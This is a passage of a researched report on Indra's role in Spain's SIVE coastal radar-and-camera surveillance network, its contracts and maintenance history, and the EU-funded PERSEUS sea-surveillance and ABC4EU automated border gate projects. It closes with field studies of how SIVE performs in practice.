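# Indra and border surveillance: Spain's SIVE coastal system and the EU-funded border projects

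## What SIVE is and what Indra built

The Sistema Integrado de Vigilancia Exterior (SIVE) is a network of radars and cameras along Spain's coasts. The Guardia Civil, the police force with military status that guards those coasts, has used it since 2002 to find small boats carrying migrants or drugs and direct patrols towards them. Indra, a Spanish defence and technology company whose largest shareholder is the Spanish state, built much of the network. It later sold similar systems to other governments and coordinated two EU-funded research projects, PERSEUS on surveillance at sea and ABC4EU on automated passport gates.

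SIVE is a national system with European connections. Frontex, the EU's border and coast guard agency, operates the hub of EUROSUR, the network through which national border authorities share surveillance information. *Europe's techno borders* (Jones, Lanneau and Maccanico, 2023) describes how each country's national coordination centre connects to that hub and passes on data from drones, cameras and other sensors. The Entry/Exit System (EES) is an EU database that replaces passport stamps by recording the border crossings and biometrics of short-stay visitors from outside the EU. It applies more to airports and border posts than to the coast.

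Spain has 5,940 km of coast on the mainland, 910 km in the Balearic Islands and 1,126 km in the Canaries, according to the Guardia Civil's border management strategy (2023). *Mejora de los sensores optrónicos del SIVE* (Pérez Alcaraz, 2025), a Guardia Civil presentation on new sensors, traces the idea for SIVE to one part of it, the Strait of Gibraltar, where irregular crossings and smuggling in the 1990s created a need to detect boats, follow them, and intercept or rescue them. The first deployment entered service in 2002 as a prototype and test bed. *Spain*, a short notice by the civil liberties group Statewatch, places the official start in early August, after tests in the Canary Islands. The first phase covered the coast of Cádiz province, which includes the port of Algeciras and was receiving large numbers of migrant dinghies. The plan was to extend the system west to Huelva and east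 to Almería.

### From radar echo to patrol boat

When an inflatable leaves the Moroccan coast at night, the first part of SIVE to detect it is the radar at a sensor station, usually on high ground near the shore. The radar sends out pulses from a rotating antenna. The time each echo takes to return gives the distance, and the antenna's bearing at that moment gives the direction. Software discards echoes below a set strength and links the rest, sweep after sweep, into a track with a course and a speed. Any modern coastal radar does this without human help. *Sistemas de vigilancia costera*, Indra's sales brochure for the product line to which SIVE belongs, says operators can draw alert zones and blind zones on the map, so people decide in advance where a track deserves attention and where the software should ignore it.

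A radar track does not show what kind of vessel it is. Larger ships broadcast their identity by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which SIVE-type systems can receive, but a smuggler's boat normally has no transmitter or has it switched off. So the operator uses the optronic sensor, a unit of daylight and infrared cameras at the station. The operator can steer it from the command centre, the room that receives data from all stations in a province, and view the daylight and infrared pictures side by side. Some surveillance systems point the camera at a radar track automatically. Indra does not mention this function in the brochure, and even with it a person has to judge whether the picture shows a fishing boat, a yacht or a crowded dinghy.

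The command centre also has a map showing the radar tracks and the positions of the interception units, so the operator can see which patrol is closest. Guardia Civil personnel decide whether to send one. In a press release about a later deployment, Indra (2011) said the force operates the centre and uses it to coordinate the response to crime or emergencies. The company's system does not cover what the patrol does once sent, such as making an arrest or carrying out a rescue.

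Indra did not supply all of the software above the stations. In 2013 the Guardia Civil chose another Spanish company, GMV, to supply and install the regional surveillance centre for the Mediterranean in Valencia, according to GMV's *Centro de Control SIVE para el Mediterráneo* (2013). GMV said the centre merges radar tracks and video from the SIVE stations on the Mediterranean coast, and also receives AIS data, satellite information and reports from other countries through Spain's national coordination centre.

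There is no public sign that machine learning had entered this chain by the spring of 2025. Indra's brochure mentions a wide variety of video-processing algorithms, which could mean anything from image stabilisation to motion detection, but it doesn't mention software that learns to recognise boats. Pérez Alcaraz listed "more autonomous operation based on artificial intelligence" as something the force needed from its existing sensors, along with longer range and a better signal, which suggests that they didn't yet have it. The criteria for the current upgrade around the Strait, published in Spain's official gazette, don't reward artificial intelligence either. According to the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Anuncio de formalización de contratos* (2025), bidders could earn points for extra 3D radars, duplicate cameras, a more reliable data network and protection against drones, but not for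 artificial intelligence, though the full technical specifications could still require it.

Pérez Alcaraz presented research on cameras for large sea areas, cameras for land borders and rivers, and equipment for physically stopping boats. The work on stopping boats has a budget of €5.28 million, partly from the EU's regional development fund, according to El Faro de Ceuta. The equipment is meant to stop a suspect vessel without hurting the officers or the people on board, which SIVE cannot do because it is a system of sensors.

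### How much warning it gives

According to Statewatch, the original system could detect a boat from 10 km away. A boat detected 10 km from shore and heading straight in would land after about 32 minutes at 10 knots (18.5 km/h), a plausible speed for a loaded dinghy, or about 8 minutes at 40 knots (74 km/h), which a fast smuggling launch can reach.

The whole response has to fit into that interval. If the operator needs three minutes to find the boat on camera and call a patrol, a patrol vessel doing 30 knots can cover about 27 km before the dinghy lands, but less than 5 km before the fast launch does. To intercept the launch, the patrol vessel therefore has to be nearby already. Doubling the detection distance to 20 km doubles the warning time to about 65 minutes for the dinghy and 16 minutes for the launch.

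The curve of the earth does not explain a limit of 10 km. As a rule of thumb, radar can reach a distance in kilometres of about 4.1 times the sum of two square roots, those of the heights in metres of the antenna and of the target. An antenna 100 metres up and a boat that rises one metre from the water give about 45 km. Small boats drop out of detection long before that, for two physical reasons. (The numbers that follow are illustrative and are not SIVE's specifications.)

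Inflatables and small wooden boats are hard to detect by radar partly because rubber, wood and people reflect far less than a steel hull. The returning signal also falls with the fourth power of distance, because the pulse spreads out on its way to the target and the echo spreads again on its way back. If an inflatable reflects a hundredth as much as a fishing vessel, its detection range is shorter by a factor of about 3.2, the fourth root of 100. A radar that can just detect the fishing vessel at 30 km would detect the inflatable at about 9.5 km.

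The other is sea clutter, the echo from the waves. A radar cannot separate objects within the same small patch of sea. With a beam half a degree wide and a resolution of 15 metres in distance, that patch measures about 1,300 square metres at 10 km. If every 1,000 square metres of rough water has a radar cross-section (a measure of how strongly something reflects radar) of one square metre, the waves in the patch return a stronger echo than a boat with a cross-section of one square metre. A more powerful transmitter does not help, because it strengthens both echoes equally. Comparing several sweeps can separate a steady echo from shifting waves, but adds some delay. Otherwise, raising the detection threshold reduces the number of false tracks on the screen but also hides real boats.

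A single range figure for SIVE is therefore nearly meaningless without the size of the boat and the state of the sea. In its brochure, Indra lists small-boat detection as a speciality of the system but gives no range, detection rate or false-alarm rate. It promises a minimum availability of 95%, which would allow about 18 days out of service a year.

### What Indra sold, and for how much

Indra's own announcements are the main record of its early work on SIVE. In April 2008, Indra (2008) reported that the Interior Ministry had chosen it to equip the coasts of Murcia and Ibiza for €7.1 million and to add one sensor station in Almería for €1.9 million. Contracts from 2004 and 2006 had already covered Almería, Huelva and Gran Canaria. An undated Indra release describes a €7.4 million order for six sensor stations and a command centre in Pontevedra, Galicia, where inlets and islets give smugglers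 many places to hide. The order must date from between 2008 and 2011, because the company lists Murcia and Ibiza as finished in that release and Pontevedra as under way in its release of May 2011. The May 2011 release announced a €2.9 million system for Tarragona with three stations, a relay station and a command centre. That system could connect by satellite to mobile units from other provinces.

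Dividing the price by the number of stations gives about €1.2 million in Pontevedra and just under €1 million in Tarragona, command centre included. These are modest sums for a defence company that reported revenue of more than €2.5 billion in 2010. SIVE probably mattered to Indra at least as much as a reference for sales elsewhere as it did for revenue. Hong Kong and Latvia signed in 2007, and Romania and Portugal followed in the company's lists. (The summary of the Pontevedra release has Lithuania instead of Latvia, but the release's text and every other Indra document have Latvia, so Lithuania is likely a slip.) By 2011, Indra reported that its systems covered 500 km of Latvian coast and 250 km of Romania's Black Sea coast. In Hong Kong, it was covering a territory of more than 200 islands and connecting the surveillance to the port's traffic control. According to the brochure, these coastal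 systems share most of their technology with the ones Indra sells to harbours such as Southampton and Valencia.

One figure puts total spending at €230 million for 2000–2008, but it is unconfirmed. The 2008 contracts account for only €9 million of it, and Indra did not give the value of its 2004 and 2006 awards when it announced the 2008 ones. Patrol boats, buildings, staff and other suppliers could make up the rest, depending on what the total includes.

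The EU contribution is also clearer for later years than for the early ones. The Spanish Ministry of the Interior's *Border and Visa Instrument Projects* puts Spain's 2014–2020 allocation from the EU's border and visa fund at €260.23 million for all border and visa purposes. Some of that money supported systems related to SIVE. EU funds covered about €14.6 million of the €17.9 million cost of work on SIRDEE, the encrypted police radio network to which Indra connected its SIVE command centres.

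Contracts and announcements like these are good evidence of whom the ministry paid, when, and for which stretch of coast, but very poor evidence of how well the system works. Indra has nonetheless used them to argue that it works. In the Tarragona release, the company called SIVE's effectiveness "already proved" and pointed to 3,632 irregular arrivals on Spanish coasts in 2010, half the 7,285 of 2009 and 80% below the 18,517 of 2001. The drop is real, but the release contains no evidence linking it to the radars. Fewer people may have set out, Morocco may have stopped more of them, or they may have taken other routes. Testing the system would require comparing the boats SIVE detected with all the boats that came, and Indra offered no such comparison.

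### Who maintains and modernises SIVE now

Indra lost its leading position in September 2022, when the Guardia Civil divided maintenance of the fixed stations into seven lots. Escribano Mechanical & Engineering, a family-owned Spanish maker of cameras and weapon systems, won four of them. In a press release published by Joint Forces as *Guardia Civil Awards SIVE Contract To ESCRIBANO* (2022), Escribano valued its four lots at more than €19 million and Indra's two at about €3.4 million. It added that it had not bid for Indra's two.

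In the same release, Escribano, a competitor, claimed that companies such as Indra had been in charge of maintenance for "more than 20 years". That is an exaggeration, since the first deployment had entered service only in August 2002. Escribano also called the equipment it was replacing obsolete and foreign, and said its own OTEOS camera had a range of 20 km. The Guardia Civil had selected that camera in 2020 to modernise SIVE, so Escribano was already involved in the system before it won the maintenance. Indra's design allowed for other companies' equipment, and the brochure advertises that any radar or optronic sensor on the market will fit.

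*Anuncio de formalización de contratos* (2022), the official record in the Boletín Oficial del Estado, confirms most of this but does not include the Las Palmas lot, so the source for that award is Escribano's own statement. The Guardia Civil has since opened a new tender with redrawn zones. *Contratación de un servicio de mantenimiento integral para los despliegues fijos* (2025), the notice in the EU's procurement journal, TED, gives the value of each new regional lot.

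| Area | 2022 winner | 2022 value (€ million) | New tender, estimated value (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenerife | Indra | 1.82 | 23.83, with Las Palmas |
| Las Palmas | Escribano | over 4.2 (by subtraction) | with Tenerife |
| Strait: Cádiz, Algeciras, Huelva, Ceuta | Escribano | 4.94 | 25.83, with Galicia |
| Galicia | Indra | 1.63 | with the Strait |
| South-east: Málaga to Murcia | Escribano | 4.73 | 17.42 |
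| Levante and Balearics | Escribano | 5.11 | 20.74 |
| Logistics support | TRC | 0.80 | 2.31 (by subtraction) |

The 2022 winning values are probably budget ceilings rather than the prices the companies offered. For each of the Indra and Escribano lots in the notice, the winning value equals the highest bid. If these were the actual prices, the Guardia Civil would have chosen the most expensive offer every time. In the logistics lot, the only bidder, a small technology firm called TRC, offered €764,928, but the award is listed as €798,000.

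The new total of €90.12 million covers five years, or about €18 million a year. The contract runs for 36 months with up to two one-year extensions, and EU procurement rules require the estimated value to include possible extensions. The higher total therefore does not mean that maintenance has become four times as expensive. The 2022 contracts drew on the EU's border management and visa fund, whereas the buyer marked the regional lots in the new tender as having no EU funding.

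Requests to take part were due on 13 February 2026, according to the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Anuncio de licitación* (2026). It remains unclear who won, so the 2022 award is still the latest firm information on who maintains SIVE. Under the new zones, Indra's two small lots no longer exist separately, so it has to win a much larger area to keep any regional maintenance. One bidder may win up to four of the five lots, enough to cover every stretch of coast.

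Escribano also won the main modernisation contract. In May 2022 the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2022) published a tender to update SIVE in Cádiz, Algeciras and Ceuta, with an estimated value of €25.77 million. In November 2023 the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2023) published a second tender for the same three commands, with the same estimated value and a term of 34 months. This is the €25 million upgrade that Gibraltar Chronicle's *Spain to upgrade Strait surveillance system* reported. The ministry awarded the contract on 18 February 2025 to Escribano, whose offer of €23.02 million was the lowest of four, according to the Boletín Oficial del Estado. If the work keeps to its term, it should finish in early 2028.

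By the date of that award, Escribano's co-owner was running Indra. Mediabanco's *Ángel Escribano, nombrado nuevo presidente ejecutivo de Indra Group* (2025) carries the company's statement of 21 January 2025 on the appointment. Ángel Escribano and his brother Javier, the chairman of EM&E, together held 14.3% of Indra. For over a year, the same family had a leading role in both companies that maintained SIVE's stations. The timing alone is no evidence of favour, because the ministry had opened the tender more than a year before the appointment and price counted for half the points.

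A merger would have made that arrangement permanent. Indra and EM&E made known in April 2025 that they intended to merge, and in January 2026 Indra's board, including three members from the state holding company SEPI, backed starting talks, according to analysts quoted by El Cronista. SEPI then told Indra to resolve the conflict of interest first, since Indra's chairman had interests on both sides of the deal. After a SEPI statement on 18 March 2026, EM&E withdrew and Indra stopped studying the merger, El Cronista reported.

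Ángel Escribano resigned at the start of April, and the government, through SEPI's 28% stake, put forward Ángel Simón, a former executive of the La Caixa group, as the new chairman (Ara, *Ángel Simón, president of Indra*, 2026). The brothers sold their shares in May (Ara, 2026). The Corner's *Escribano sells 14.3% stake in Indra for €1.322 billion* based that figure on the previous day's closing price and noted that Javier was also leaving the board. By September, Simón had removed five executives from the Escribano period (Granda, *Simón da un vuelco a la cúpula de Indra*, 2026), and EM&E was exploring a stock market listing (El Español, *Escribano explora la salida a bolsa de EM&E tras la frustrada fusión*, 2026). Had the purchase gone through, Indra would have regained most of the SIVE maintenance it lost in 2022, along with the Strait upgrade, but a competitor still holds that work.

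## Indra's EU-funded trials of sea surveillance and automated border gates

While installing SIVE stations, Indra coordinated two projects under the EU's research programme for 2007–2013. PERSEUS, which ran from 2011 to 2015, tried to connect the maritime surveillance systems of several countries. ABC4EU, which began in January 2014, tested automated border control gates (ABC gates) that could also handle travellers from outside the EU. Both projects held trials at real borders, so they could have produced the performance figures missing from Indra's contracts and brochures.

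### PERSEUS: linking national command centres

PERSEUS cost €43.6 million, of which the EU paid €27.8 million. Indra led a consortium of 29 partners, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on PERSEUS, published in the EU's database of research projects. The partners included makers of surveillance systems and the authorities that would use them. (The CORDIS project page lists 32 participants besides the coordinator, including one that left.)

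Each Mediterranean country watched its own waters with its own software, so a boat could leave one country's screens before a neighbour knew to look for it. The partners addressed this with a common data model, a shared format for describing what each centre detects. Such a format specifies, for instance, how to write a position and a time, which units to use for speed, and how to record which sensor produced a track. Each centre then needs only one translator between its own software and the shared format. Connecting every pair of five command applications would take ten two-way translators, compared with five using a common format. For twenty applications, it would take 190, compared with 20.

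Even when two reports share a format, the software has to work out whether they describe the same boat. If one comes from a Spanish radar and the other from a Portuguese aircraft, it has to compare their positions and times. A launch doing 30 knots covers more than 900 metres in a minute, so if the two clocks disagree by a minute, the software can record one boat as two.

The western campaign took place in the second half of 2013. The partners installed five command applications in Italy, France, Spain and Portugal, and authorities from five member states took part in the validation. The eastern campaign, in the second half of 2014, consisted of two of the project's five exercises. It used up to 13 surveillance assets and technologies and six software applications written for it. Over both campaigns, the partners analysed and tested nearly 40 technologies, products and services, including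 aircraft, drones, coastal stations and autonomous underwater vehicles. The scenarios were drug smuggling and irregular migration.

One of the project's aims was "increasingly automated detection of abnormal vessel behaviours". The only similar feature in the final report is a set of outside data services that sent the national centres "automatic alerts", weather forecasts and ship positions received by satellite. The report doesn't explain what triggered an alert. Systems of this type usually flag a ship that switches off its AIS transmitter, loiters, meets another vessel at sea or leaves the normal shipping lanes. They can only detect this behaviour in a vessel that is already being tracked. Finding a dinghy without a transmitter is harder, and it cannot trigger an alert until a radar, camera or aircraft has detected it.

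Even a good alert system can overwhelm its operators with false alerts. Suppose 10,000 vessels cross an area in a day, ten of them are smuggling, and the software catches 90% of the smugglers but wrongly flags 1% of the other vessels. It would produce nine correct alerts and about 100 false ones. An authority deciding whether to buy the software would need to know both rates.

### What the PERSEUS trials measured

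The figures in the final report on the sea surveillance trials measure activity: nearly 150 conclusions and recommendations, up to 15 specialised publications and more than 140 dissemination events. CORDIS reports that coast guards in the western campaign had "outstanding results" in detecting small boats far from shore, but does not state how many boats they looked for, how many they found, at what distance or in what sea conditions. The most practically important claim is that authorities kept using the six eastern applications, in whole or in part, after the exercises. This would be good evidence that the applications were useful if the report named the authorities.

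A demonstration run by suppliers and their prospective customers can still show whether a track entered in Lisbon appears correctly in Rome, which tests the data model, and whether officers can task a patrol aircraft through the new software. PERSEUS also had to get information from classified military equipment declassified before civilian partners could see it, a problem that a laboratory test would probably have missed.

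The people running an exercise usually know that a target is coming and have an interest in finding it, so a fair test of detection would send out boats of known size at random times, without telling the operators, and count how many the operators found. If they found 48 of 60 boats, the estimated detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 68% to 88%. Five exercises with dozens of aircraft, ships and sensors could probably have included 60 such launches.

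According to the report, the benefits to society would also outweigh the €43.6 million cost of PERSEUS if the effects its analysts identified changed by only 1–2%. The report gives no workings, but the analysts must have valued those effects at roughly €2.18 billion to €4.36 billion in total. The harm done by drug trafficking and deaths at sea could easily reach that level, so the figure is not absurd. But the calculation shows only how large an improvement PERSEUS would need to break even, and the trials did not measure whether it would deliver that improvement.

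The cost also looks too low. The €43.6 million paid for research and exercises, not for equipping the Mediterranean countries or running the system. If those cost ten times as much, the necessary improvement would rise to 10–20%, a far more demanding claim.

### How an automated gate checks a traveller

ABC4EU had €16.8 million in funding, according to eSmartCity (2017). It started with 15 partners from eight countries and built on gates that Indra already sold. In Indra's design, the traveller puts a passport on a reader at a kiosk that also has a fingerprint sensor and facial recognition cameras. The device examines the printed page and reads the chip, which holds the traveller's details and photograph.

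The gate then has to check that the chip's data is authentic. The issuing authority signs the data digitally, so any later change to the photograph invalidates the signature. To check the signature, the gate needs the signer's certificate, and to verify that certificate it needs another from the issuing country. Missing signer's certificates turned out to be a serious practical problem. During the first pilots, the IT company Atos, which developed the application for the project's handheld device, found that 53% of electronic passports did not contain one, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on ABC4EU, which does not give the number of passports. Such a passport can still be genuine, but the gate has to get the certificate from somewhere else.

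The port of Algeciras was harder still because almost all the travellers there came from Morocco, which did not supply the country certificate. Indra added a function that could propose a signer's certificate as a candidate for trust without the country certificate. This would allow more automation but provide less assurance, because a forger can also create a certificate and sign a false passport with it. A match between passport and certificate therefore proves little without an independent reason to trust the signer. The partners tried the function in the final pilots and proposed it as a basis for common practice, but the report contains no figures on how often it accepted or rejected a document.

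The gate's software then compares a live image of the traveller's face with the photograph on the passport chip and produces a similarity score. Raising the pass threshold stops more impostors but also turns away more genuine travellers. The University of Milan tested seven ways of combining face and fingerprint scores. Indra's gate used the fingerprint only when the face score was neither good enough to pass nor bad enough to fail, which spared most people a second check. Fingerprints on the chip are better protected than the photograph, and a reader needs the issuing country's authorisation to open them. The partners tested this with pre-production Spanish passports lent by the police, so the test did not show how many foreign passports a Spanish gate could have read fingerprints from.

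The gate also has to check that the face belongs to a living person standing in front of it. Researchers at Rey Juan Carlos University in Madrid tried to fool the system with printed faces, some with the eyes cut out so that the attacker could blink behind the paper. They also used faces on phones and tablets, paper masks, a silicone mask moulded to a particular person, and a face on a shirt. To detect these attacks, they studied colour, infrared, near-infrared and depth sensors, since a flat sheet of paper has the wrong shape and silicone may reflect infrared light differently from skin. They built their own database of attacks because the existing ones did not fit conditions at a border gate. The summary does not report how many of the attacks succeeded.

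Finally, the gate searches police databases and, for visitors from outside the EU, visa and entry records. An overhead 3D sensor checks for a second head and pair of shoulders, in case someone is following close behind. The door opens if the traveller passes all the checks.

### The ABC4EU pilots

The partners first piloted prototypes at Madrid-Barajas and Lisbon airports and the port of Algeciras, then tested revised systems at Lisbon, Algeciras and Calafat, a land crossing in Romania. At Madrid, staff invited travellers from outside the EU to take part and sign a consent form. A police officer registered them in a prototype of the Entry/Exit System at a desk away from the normal queue, then accompanied them to the gate or to an officer with the handheld device. The travellers and their passports were real, but the travellers were volunteers with an escort, and ordinary passengers would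 probably be slower.

PwC, the consultancy in charge of validation, drew up forms for recording how long each step took, from placing the passport to capturing fingerprints, and how many attempts it needed. Atos logged the times at the registration desk and treated the complete EES registration as the most important measurement. The project's final report does not include any of those times, any rates of false acceptance or false rejection, or the total number of people who went through the gates. CORDIS records, without giving figures, that one partner, Cognitec, improved its face recognition and that Indra "successfully tested" its detection of people following others through the gate.

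The most reliable traveller numbers are for surveys, which covered 39 people in the preliminary phase and 217 in the final one. The report sums up the responses by calling automation for non-EU travellers "very welcome", but gives no percentages. A sample of 217 is large enough to show whether people broadly like a gate, but far too small to measure how often it makes errors. Even if all 217 had crossed without an error, the true error rate could still have been as high as about 1.4%. For comparison, the EU's own Smart Borders pilot in 2015 involved 58,000 travellers at 18 crossing points in 12 countries, according to eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's border databases.

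The pilots were more useful for finding design faults. The first prototype could not properly register people with missing fingers or injured hands, so the final version let officers exempt them temporarily or permanently. The prototype also treated each passport as a separate account, so a person with two passports could have two records. The developers rebuilt the system to organise records by person. Another partner, Dermalog, noticed that travellers often put their fingers on the passport reader and their passport on the fingerprint reader, and developed one scanner for both. In one of the report's few admissions of failure, the partners said the device was too immature to integrate and that they had withdrawn it from the pilots.

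EU policy also changed during the project. In April 2016 the European Commission dropped its plan for a central programme for pre-checked frequent travellers and left such schemes to individual countries. Atos spent a month working out the consequences and had to change what it was building.

### What the legal and ethical work changed

Eticas, a Barcelona consultancy, reviewed the project from the start. By early 2016 it had found little evidence of gains in security, cost or convenience, and no specific legal basis for automated checks. It also pointed out that the law then allowed officers to check EU citizens against security databases only on a "non-systematic" basis, whereas a gate checks everyone.

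This work clearly affected how the partners ran the trials. Eticas designed the consent forms, helped prepare the notifications to the Spanish data protection authority, and drew up rules for limiting and deleting personal data. Its effect on the gates is harder to find. The final report credits the first pilots with the exemption for people who cannot give fingerprints. The conflict over systematic checks largely disappeared because, from April 2017, EU law required systematic database checks on EU citizens too.

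The head of Eticas was blunter in public. In *Protect rights at automated borders*, a comment in *Nature* that DataEthics reprinted, Clavell (2017) wrote of being startled by "the lack of serious assessment" of the EU's border plans. The comment, which does not name ABC4EU, drew on a survey of more than 1,500 passengers, focus groups with guards at two airports and observation at 18 crossing points, embassies and visa offices. Clavell reported that gates had missed people using someone else's passport and had mistaken a portrait on a T-shirt for a traveller's face. Travellers also had no established way to contest a machine's mistake. The article gives no error counts, and Clavell declared an interest as director of a company funded to research such issues. Still, a project insider complained about missing evidence a year before ABC4EU ended, and the final report supplied little of it.

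### Indra's gates in service and the Entry/Exit System

Indra was installing gates while the research was under way. In October 2014 the Interior Ministry awarded five contract lots, worth about €3.4 million before tax, to a joint venture of Indra and Informática El Corte Inglés, the IT arm of the department store group. Madrid and Barcelona accounted for €1.23 million each, and smaller lots covered Palma de Mallorca, Tenerife South and the connection of gates to central systems. The joint venture also received €29,400 to integrate the gates at Barcelona and Algeciras (Boletín Oficial del Estado (2015)).

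By mid-2015 Indra reported 124 ABC systems at seven Spanish airports, plus an installation at Algeciras, according to Identity Week's *Indra steps up biometric border control deployment*. Indra said the whole check took "a few seconds". The figure is good evidence that Spain bought the technology, but it doesn't show how often the gates failed. The gates served adult citizens of the European Economic Area, while ABC4EU was testing the more difficult case of visitors from outside it, whom the EES now registers.

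Other companies won the main contracts to prepare Spain for the EES. In August 2021 the ministry chose Everis, now NTT DATA, to build the national system for €6.37 million, according to the Boletín Oficial del Estado. The only other bid, from a company not named in the notice, was about €30,000 higher. In April 2022 Thales won the €11.6 million contract for equipment at staffed border posts, also according to the Boletín Oficial del Estado. Thales worked with the IT company Inetum on new gates at two airports as well (Identity Week, *Thales and Inetum deliver border management at Valencia and Bilbao airports*). There may be smaller contracts or upgrades to Indra's older gates, but these awards give Indra no part in installing the EES in Spain.

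Indra has a role at the European level through its subsidiary Minsait, which holds 70% of a consortium that tests software for eu-LISA's central systems, including the EES, under a six-year contract worth €180 million, The Diplomat reported. That value is probably a ceiling. eu-LISA's *Ex post publication report 2024* lists €10.0 million for the contract, and its *Ex post publication report 2025* lists €12.1 million. If those are annual amounts, they are about a third and two-fifths of the €30 million a year that the contract's reported value implies. IBM, Atos and Leonardo were contracted to build and maintain the central EES, according to eu-LISA's *today we placed the cornerstone of the new Information architecture* (2019).

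AlgorithmWatch's *The Seamless Surveillance Machine* credits ABC4EU with having "laid the building blocks" for the EES. The claim has some basis, since the project tested a working prototype and Atos took part in both ABC4EU and the EES. But the EU had proposed an entry/exit system before ABC4EU began, and there is no public evidence that the final system reused the project's software. It would be safer to say that ABC4EU tried out parts of the EES in advance.

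The EES became mandatory in October 2025. In August 2026, during its first full summer, Euronews' *El nuevo sistema fronterizo europeo dispara las colas en aeropuertos* (2026) reported that it had doubled waiting times. Spain kept to full checks in September while nine other EU countries delayed them, according to The Leader's *Spain Presses Ahead with EES* (2026). Galen's *Palma de Mallorca Airport Introduces Full EES Biometric Border Checks* (2026) reported that the airport ended its temporary suspensions of biometric checks on 6 September. By November the dispute had reached the courts, according to Qué!'s *Caos en las fronteras de Europa por el EES* (2026). In December the travel industry was still calling the waits "unacceptable", according to Cudahy's *EES waits at Europe airports 'unacceptable,' travel sector says* (2026).

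These queues make it more regrettable that the ABC4EU registration times are missing, since Atos recorded them years before airports had to plan for registration. If registration adds one minute for each of 180 passengers on a flight, and four officers share the work, the last passenger waits an extra 45 minutes. The project warned in its final report that the EES would mean a "huge change" in staffing and clearance times.

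### Indra's share of EU border research

Indra is not on Statewatch's list of the 20 largest recipients of EU border research money for 2014–2022. This is partly because PERSEUS began in 2011 and the money for both projects came from the earlier research programme. Its absence also suggests that Indra did not remain among the leading recipients afterwards. Coordinators also share a project's budget with their partners. Divided equally, the EU's contribution to PERSEUS would have come to less than €1 million per partner, although a coordinator usually receives more than the average.

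Indra's more recent EU-funded work includes SMAUG, a port and underwater security project with trials at Valencia in 2026. SMAUG is part of the company's maritime business, but it deals with threats in and around harbours, so treating it as a project like PERSEUS would overstate Indra's current role in research on migration control.

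## What studies of SIVE in use have found

Indra's contracts and EU-funded trials don't show how often SIVE finds a boat or what happens to the people in it. Researchers have studied both questions using official counts of intercepted migrants and by visiting and interviewing the people who run the system. The counts leave out anyone who landed unseen, and the fieldwork covers only a few control rooms for short periods.

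### Interceptions and the smugglers' response

The main early analysis is Carling (2007), *Migration Control and Migrant Fatalities at the Spanish-African Borders*. Carling, a migration researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, judged advanced surveillance necessary for controlling unauthorised migration but far from sufficient. An article based on that study, Migration Information Source's *The Merits and Limitations of Spain's High-Tech Border Control*, puts SIVE's budget for 1999–2004 at about €150 million, or about €1,800 per migrant intercepted in that period.

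That works out at roughly 83,000 interceptions. The €1,800 is an average across all of them, not the cost of each extra interception SIVE made possible. The Guardia Civil would have caught many of these people anyway, and it also uses SIVE against drug smuggling. If only one interception in five depended on the system, each of those would have cost €9,000.

Smugglers adapted to SIVE by replacing wooden fishing boats with fast inflatables carrying up to 70 people, and by sending several boats together, which fanned out near the coast. More importantly, according to Migration Information Source, they came to accept that the Guardia Civil would catch the boat. A smuggler who expects to lose a boat will buy a cheap one, leave the passengers to steer it, and carry more people in the space that return fuel would have taken. Better detection can therefore make a crossing more dangerous even if the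 route stays the same.

### Inside the control rooms

For *Situating Border Control*, Fisher (2018) watched guards operate SIVE in Ceuta and Algeciras. The Guardia Civil refused long-term observation but allowed three visits to the control rooms in 2013 and 2014, and one to a camera van at the Ceuta fence.

The radar showed only objects that moved faster than two knots for at least eight seconds. That threshold suits detecting drug boats moving at 40 knots, but migrants' boats often travel at one to three knots, so they appeared as an occasional blip or not at all. A boat moving at two knots takes nearly four hours to cover the last 14 km to the coast, which leaves plenty of time to respond if somebody notices it.

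In Ceuta, the guards had muted most of the radar picture within one nautical mile (1.85 km) of the shore because plants, rocks and waves kept triggering it. As a result, the radar did not show people paddling along the coast in toy dinghies, a common way to reach the city. Unmuting the area would have overwhelmed the operator with false alarms. In Algeciras, a senior guard once used the camera to check some alarming radar echoes and found migrating birds.

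Fisher notes that Indra told customers the cameras could detect a small boat at 20 km by day and 13 km by night. Recognising the boat is harder. One guard said that a migrant boat appears on the infrared picture as a tiny source of heat, which is easy to confuse with a dead pixel. Zooming in to check also takes the rest of the sea out of view.

Three guards were on duty in Algeciras, but often only one was in the room, and that person also filtered reports of fires and robberies for Madrid, answered the phone and did paperwork. Guards at both sites thought it took at least ten years to become proficient.

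Spain and Morocco, not Indra, decided what happened after a detection, and the response varied by location. Guards in Ceuta who saw a boat in Moroccan waters alerted Moroccan forces, who were expected to take the passengers back. In Algeciras, operators usually saw migrant boats only once they had reached international waters, where Moroccan patrols were unlikely to respond, so a detection there tended to start a Spanish rescue that could bring the passengers safely to Spain.

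### The Canary Islands ten years later

Bellio, Lancho Bances and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Technologies for Migration Control at the Spanish Southern Border*, found many of the same problems. They did 34 interviews in Ceuta, Melilla and the Canaries for EuroMed Rights, a network of human rights groups, and AlgoRace, a Spanish anti-racist project. Both organisations campaign on migration, but much of the most critical detail comes from Guardia Civil officers, rescue workers and a manager at Escribano.

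The Canary Islands had 24 stations with a range of about 19 to 22 km, and bad weather could halve the cameras' range. Seven operators covered the 17 stations in Las Palmas province alongside other duties. If they were the only operators and each worked 37.5 hours a week, an average of about 1.6 would have been on duty at any time, before accounting for holidays and sick leave.

Waves remained SIVE's main technical problem. In 2009, the system detected a boat off Lanzarote, but the guards mistook its radar echoes for waves, and 25 people died. In 2018, SIVE failed to detect another boat off the same island, and seven people died.

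Poor upkeep and unused equipment could further reduce detection. An officer told Bellio and colleagues that technicians had "cannibalised" old cameras and radars for parts. Equipment for one post on Lanzarote sat in storage for more than a decade after the state paid for it.

The interviews also suggest that SIVE was using machine learning by 2024, although the public procurement documents do not show this. Escribano had upgraded the software with its own platform, Perseo (not the EU project PERSEUS). Perseo's manager said that it used image recognition to classify boats by outline and size, and used their position, course and speed to assess whether they were suspicious. A year later, Pérez Alcaraz still listed more autonomous AI operation among the Guardia Civil's needs, so Perseo may classify boats at only some stations, or do less than its manager described. The company gave no error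 rates.

Salvamento Marítimo, Spain's civilian sea rescue service, was testing a separate image recognition system for aircraft. The system found small objects but missed dummies thrown into the water. Bellio and colleagues report a view that automated detection is useless without enough ships to carry out the rescues. That is slightly too strong, since better information can help a single ship choose where to go first. But if every ship is already busy, a faster alert only adds to the rescues waiting for one.

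### When interception deters people

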